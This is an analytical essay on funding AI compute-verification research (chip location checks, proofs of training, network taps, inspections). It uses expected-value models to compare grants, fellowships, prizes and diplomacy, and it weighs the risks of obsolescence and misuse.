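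Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variation that might suit inspectors better, in which systems keep contacting their neighbours to show they are still together without revealing where they are. Inspectors could count the chips in a military data centre once, then use these signals to check that nobody had removed any. The army would not have to broadcast the site's position, but would still have to let inspectors in for the first count.

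Verification through export enforcement also runs in only one direction. The Chip Security Act, proposed in Congress, would cover American chips abroad, but not those in American data centres or those Huawei makes in China. Beijing would learn nothing from it about OpenAI or Anthropic. An agreement between the two countries would require each side to have its own landmark servers, and China would need a reason to believe that Nvidia had not kept copies of the chips' keys.

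The US and China might find it easier to cooperate against others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location reports could help governments keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Neither country would have to open its laboratories, and engineers from both would gain experience with a shared system. China would still have to accept a technology that American lawmakers intended to use against it.

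Successful enforcement could even weaken American demand for an agreement. As Scher and Thiergart pointed out, the US would not need one, at least for a time, if export controls and cybersecurity preserved its lead. If smuggling continues on its present scale, a deal with China may become more attractive to Washington, but American officials would then be negotiating without knowing where hundreds of thousands of chips had gone.

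## What another million dollars would achieve under each view

A million dollars would pay for about ten years of a postdoctoral researcher's work, a little over three years of an experienced engineer's, or a third of a rack of AI chips. The postdoc figure comes from *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. One of the researchers behind the 2026 design for verifying training asked for about $8,000 a month, for four to twelve months, to work on affordable proofs of how much computing a training run used. The grantmaker who approved the request liked the idea of having such technology "for if/when it's needed", so the grant's value depends on how likely governments are to need the tool and whether it will be ready in time.

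### A model with two probabilities

Let q be the chance that rival states seek a verifiable agreement in, say, the next five years. Let r be the chance that the tools are ready by then, and V the value of a verified agreement. Then

expected value = q × r × V.

People who blame a shortage of money think a grant can raise r fairly quickly. People who blame a shortage of specialists think r will hardly move until more of them join the field. If political demand is the limit, q may be so low that a higher r adds little.

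Suppose, with invented figures, that q is 0.10 and r is 0.30. A research programme that raises r to 0.40 adds 0.010V. If working tools also make governments slightly keener and raise q to 0.105, the programme adds 0.012V. Diplomacy at the same cost, with r still at 0.30, adds more than 0.010V only if it raises q by more than about 0.033. Research raised r by a third, so diplomacy has to raise q by a third to match it.

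The extra 0.002V is the least certain part. Cankaya reports that some participants at the Berkeley workshop argued that even people who consider the AI race reckless defend it by pointing to rivals, and that verification directly addresses that concern. Others thought governments currently expect more gain than harm from racing, and verification alone wouldn't change this. Better monitoring could also make governments more guarded. If q fell to 0.095, the research would still add 0.008V, and q would have to fall to 0.075 to cancel the whole benefit.

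If raising r by 0.10 costs $60 million, roughly the lower estimate for IFP's prizes, prototyping cluster and pilot data centre, each million adds about 0.00017V on average. That exceeds the million spent if a verified agreement is worth over $6 billion. To add as much, a million dollars of diplomacy would need to raise q by about 0.00056, or one chance in 1,800, which is too small an effect for anyone to measure. A series of meetings between American and Chinese specialists might well achieve that increase, but it is hard to see how private diplomacy could spend $60 million equally well.

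The formula also treats an agreement without good tools as worthless, which is too pessimistic. IFP thinks governments could make a deal today if they accepted intrusive checks, though it warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could mean a pause. If such a crude deal is worth 0.4V, the benefit of research drops from 0.010V to 0.006V, because research adds only the difference between a good deal and a crude one. Diplomacy becomes more valuable, because an extra agreement is worth something even if the tools aren't ready. It now has to raise q by only about 0.010 to match the research. The case for diplomacy is therefore stronger if inspectors and cameras could do much of the verification.

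### How the answer changes

The table returns to the simpler formula and assumes that diplomacy at the same cost raises q by 0.02.

| Case | q | r before and after research | Research adds | Diplomacy adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.010V | 0.006V |
| Demand very unlikely | 0.001 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.0001V | 0.006V |
| Tools almost ready | 0.10 | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.002V | 0.018V |

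The second row is too favorable to diplomacy. If q is only 0.001, leaders probably have strong reasons to refuse an agreement, and a few more meetings are unlikely to make one 21 times more likely. In that case, a donor might do better to leave the field or fund tools with other uses. For example, IFP suggests that AI companies could use verification to show one another that they had not trained their models on dangerous virology data.

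Low interest today doesn't mean q is close to zero, because q covers the whole period, including the months after a possible disaster. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can lead even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly.

Demand also varies between countries. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. If a group like this has a 0.30 chance of seeking an agreement worth a tenth as much as one between the US and China, research that serves both agreements adds 0.013V instead of 0.010V. Tools that suit several kinds of agreement therefore deserve some preference.

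Lead time matters most when demand appears with little warning. Suppose demand is equally likely to appear at any moment in the next five years, and that tools must work within 18 months of its first sign. If engineers start today on a tool that takes three years, it will be ready in time in 70 per cent of the cases where demand appears. If they start a year from now, that falls to 50 per cent, and if they wait for the first sign, it falls to zero. If the tool takes only one year, they can wait for the first sign and still finish in time.

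This is a reason to fund slow work first, unless it is likely to finish too late. If the danger of explosive AI progress means that demand will come within two years or not at all, the three-year tool will be ready in only a quarter of cases, even if work starts today. Equipment for existing data centres then looks better than new chips. Longview Philanthropy used similar reasoning when it asked for mechanisms that data centres could adopt within one to five years, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends that the whole field focus on systems that owners can add quickly to existing sites.

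An agreement will usually need several tools, so r is the product of their chances of being ready. Suppose those chances are 0.75 for network taps, 0.80 for recomputation and 0.50 for the search for hidden data centres, which makes r 0.30. Raising the search's chance by 0.10 increases r to 0.36, while the same increase for recomputation brings it to only about 0.34. If progress costs the same for every tool, the next dollar should go to the weakest one, but Koopmanschap and Barten doubted that costs would be the same for finding hidden sites.

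### Grants when specialists are scarce

If only 50 people can do the work and nobody can join them, a million dollars spread evenly across the field gives each of them $20,000 more and does not change r. A project grant may do slightly better by moving someone to a more useful task. Suppose a year of an engineer's time adds 0.010 to r if she works on network taps and 0.008 if she works on inference proofs. A donor who pays her to switch from proofs to taps raises r by 0.002, but will probably credit the grant with the full 0.010.

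Higher pay should attract at least some network engineers and cryptographers, so the number of specialists isn't really fixed. But some kinds of spending get around the shortage better than others.

A donor can fund fellowships for newcomers instead of bidding for people already in the field. A million dollars would pay ten fellows $100,000 each for a year. If three who would otherwise have worked elsewhere stayed, the field would grow by 6 per cent. Fellows also need supervision, and if each took up a tenth of a senior designer's time, ten would occupy one senior designer full-time. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a government fellowship to train people for the wider field of AI security and assurance, alongside a research consortium and faster ways to award grants.

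Money for general AI safety training isn't scarce. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the Coefficient Giving team that funds such efforts gave over $150 million in 2025, more than ten times the highest estimate of dedicated donations to AI verification since 2024. Persuading an existing programme to reserve ten places for hardware security could cost a donor much less than starting a new programme.

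Prizes suit problems where a funder can define success but doesn't know who is likely to achieve it. IFP adds that prizes raise a problem's prestige and draw in new people. A cryptographer at a blockchain company might enter a contest for faster proofs without giving up a well-paid job. But people already in the field may drop more important work to compete, and experts have to write the rules and judge the entries.

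A shared testbed helps existing specialists. If the 50 people in the field lose a tenth of their time waiting for equipment, removing the wait is worth about as much as hiring five more. A testbed can also bring in outsiders who have the skills but no server they are allowed to break. However, the equipment has to stay reasonably current, and a million dollars won't buy a full rack.

Long contracts make a risky career move safer. The same million could employ three engineers for one year or one engineer for just over three years. An experienced hardware attacker with a secure job might refuse the one-year offer at almost any realistic salary but accept the longer one. The donor loses some freedom to change direction, so long contracts make most sense for people whose skills are useful in several kinds of verification.

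People who can choose and organise projects are scarce too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient Giving staff, expected the foundation to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, to AI in 2026. The post explains that filling gaps where nobody has sent a good application takes far more staff time per dollar than other grantmaking. The foundation closed its call for AI governance proposals in January 2026, partly to free staff for this work. Founders are also scarce, but grantmakers can spend time looking for them, and some of the foundation's best results came from founders outside its usual circle.

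This may explain why a field can lack money while donors have plenty. If a verification project needs someone to find a founder, define the product and negotiate for chips, grantmakers may make easier grants of the same size first. At an assumed $250,000 a year, a million dollars would pay for four years of a good grantmaker's time, which might then achieve more than giving the million to existing teams.

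The history of the AI safety group Timaeus suggests that a small grant can matter more when it starts an organisation than when it is added later. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes the $143,000 that started the group in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund picked this example to promote its programme, so it is weak evidence about the average seed grant, and Timaeus doesn't specialise in verification.

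### Where the money could go

The different shortages call for different spending. The prices below use the earlier assumption of $300,000 per person-year, except for the postdocs.

| Approach | Most useful spending | What $1 million might buy |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of training | Fellowships, long contracts | Ten postdoc-years |
| Recomputation and network taps | Equipment, then independent attackers | Two engineers for a year and a server they can damage |
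| New features in chips | Open designs, or pressure on chip makers | Three engineer-years |
| Inspection | Mock inspections, then diplomacy | Nearly two years of practice for 40 reserve inspectors |
| Intelligence | Public methods for finding small sites | Three analysts for a year, with satellite images |

For proofs of training, where few people know both cryptography and large-scale training, even a failed project could save money. The applicant on Manifund thought the most likely failure was to find only secure methods that cost too much and cheap ones that an attacker could fool. The researcher could then map the trade-off between cost and security, and perhaps prove that no method can be both cheap and secure. If a year of this work, at $96,000, had a one-in-four chance of showing that the $23 million programme for all 13 open problems would fail, it would save donors almost $6 million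 on average, provided they stopped in time.

Work on recomputation and network taps can use equipment now, but the field will later need people to attack its systems. Longview Philanthropy was open to paying dedicated teams, running closed contests for vetted teams with time and equipment, or running contests open to anyone. Open contests are good for finding unknown talent, particularly for software that people can attack at home. Testing secure enclosures probably requires dedicated teams or closed contests, since few amateurs can afford to destroy several AI servers.

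Inspection is the clearest case for diplomacy, because the main thing inspectors lack is permission. IFP wants the US to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That mainly takes officials' time, which a donor can't buy. A donor could pay for mock inspections to give officials something concrete to discuss.

Intelligence fits the model least well, because only one government has to want it and it has some value without any agreement. If there is an agreement, intelligence also raises r, because taps can only monitor data centres that someone has found.

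### Money that may arrive anyway

A grant achieves less if someone else would have paid for the same work, and Anthropic's founders and employees might. All seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A funding round in February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion, and soon afterwards it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares. Governments might also start to pay if they became more worried about AI.

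None of this money is reserved for verification, and any that arrives may come late. Take the three-year tool again, with demand equally likely to appear at any moment in the next five years. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that another donor would fund it a year from now, and that otherwise nobody would. The chance that the tool is ready when demand appears is then 0.30 without a grant today and 0.70 with one. The grant therefore adds 0.40, compared with 0.70 if there were no other donor. Crowding out removes less than half of the grant's value here because an early start matters a lot for a slow tool. For a one-year tool, the other donor's money would probably arrive soon enough.

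Donors who expect a large increase in funding could prepare the field to use it. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, an essay about global health charities, advises people who give millions to build capacity to absorb next year's money instead of adding to what GiveWell, a charity evaluator, already has. For AI verification, that could mean training team leaders, finding founders and writing detailed plans for a testbed. If the increase never came, the trained people would still be useful, but a large new organisation might have to close.

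Donors should be most wary of paying for work that companies want for themselves, such as faster inference proofs and better protection for model weights.

### Obsolete designs and misuse

A tool can be finished on time and still be out of date when governments want it. If a network device lost a quarter of its usefulness each year as chips and cables changed, it would retain about 42 per cent after three years. An inspection procedure that lost 5 per cent a year would retain about 86 per cent. Amodo distinguishes between tools that can verify several claims and tools tied to one. A tool tied to one claim also becomes obsolete if governments choose a different rule.

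Buying thousands of devices in advance would therefore be a poor use of donations. Prototypes keep more of their value because engineers can apply what they learn from them to the next generation. If AI systems will soon write most of the software cheaply, donors should first fund work that AI can't speed up much, such as physical attacks on enclosures, access to real data centres, and contact between specialists from rival countries.

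Misuse is a more serious objection, because it could make the research do more harm than good. A government could use tools for monitoring chips to watch its own companies and citizens, or to cut off a firm it disliked. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, see the technology as protection against surveillance, since private proofs could replace intrusive government oversight. Either outcome is plausible, depending on the design.

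Verification tools can be abused even if states never reach an agreement. In the original example, research adds 0.010V because it helps only if states seek a deal. If the same research also created a 1 per cent chance of abuse, and that abuse did as much harm as a verified agreement would do good, the expected harm would cancel the benefit. A donor should therefore check a tool's other possible uses more carefully when an agreement is less likely.

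Some precautions cost little. Longview Philanthropy wanted location checks that reveal a chip's country but not its exact location, and strongly preferred designs that check locally. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large amounts of computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement. These precautions matter most for chips that slow down or stop without a valid licence, because whoever issues the licences could switch off a rival's or critic's chips. A network tap that only records fingerprints gives its operator much less power.
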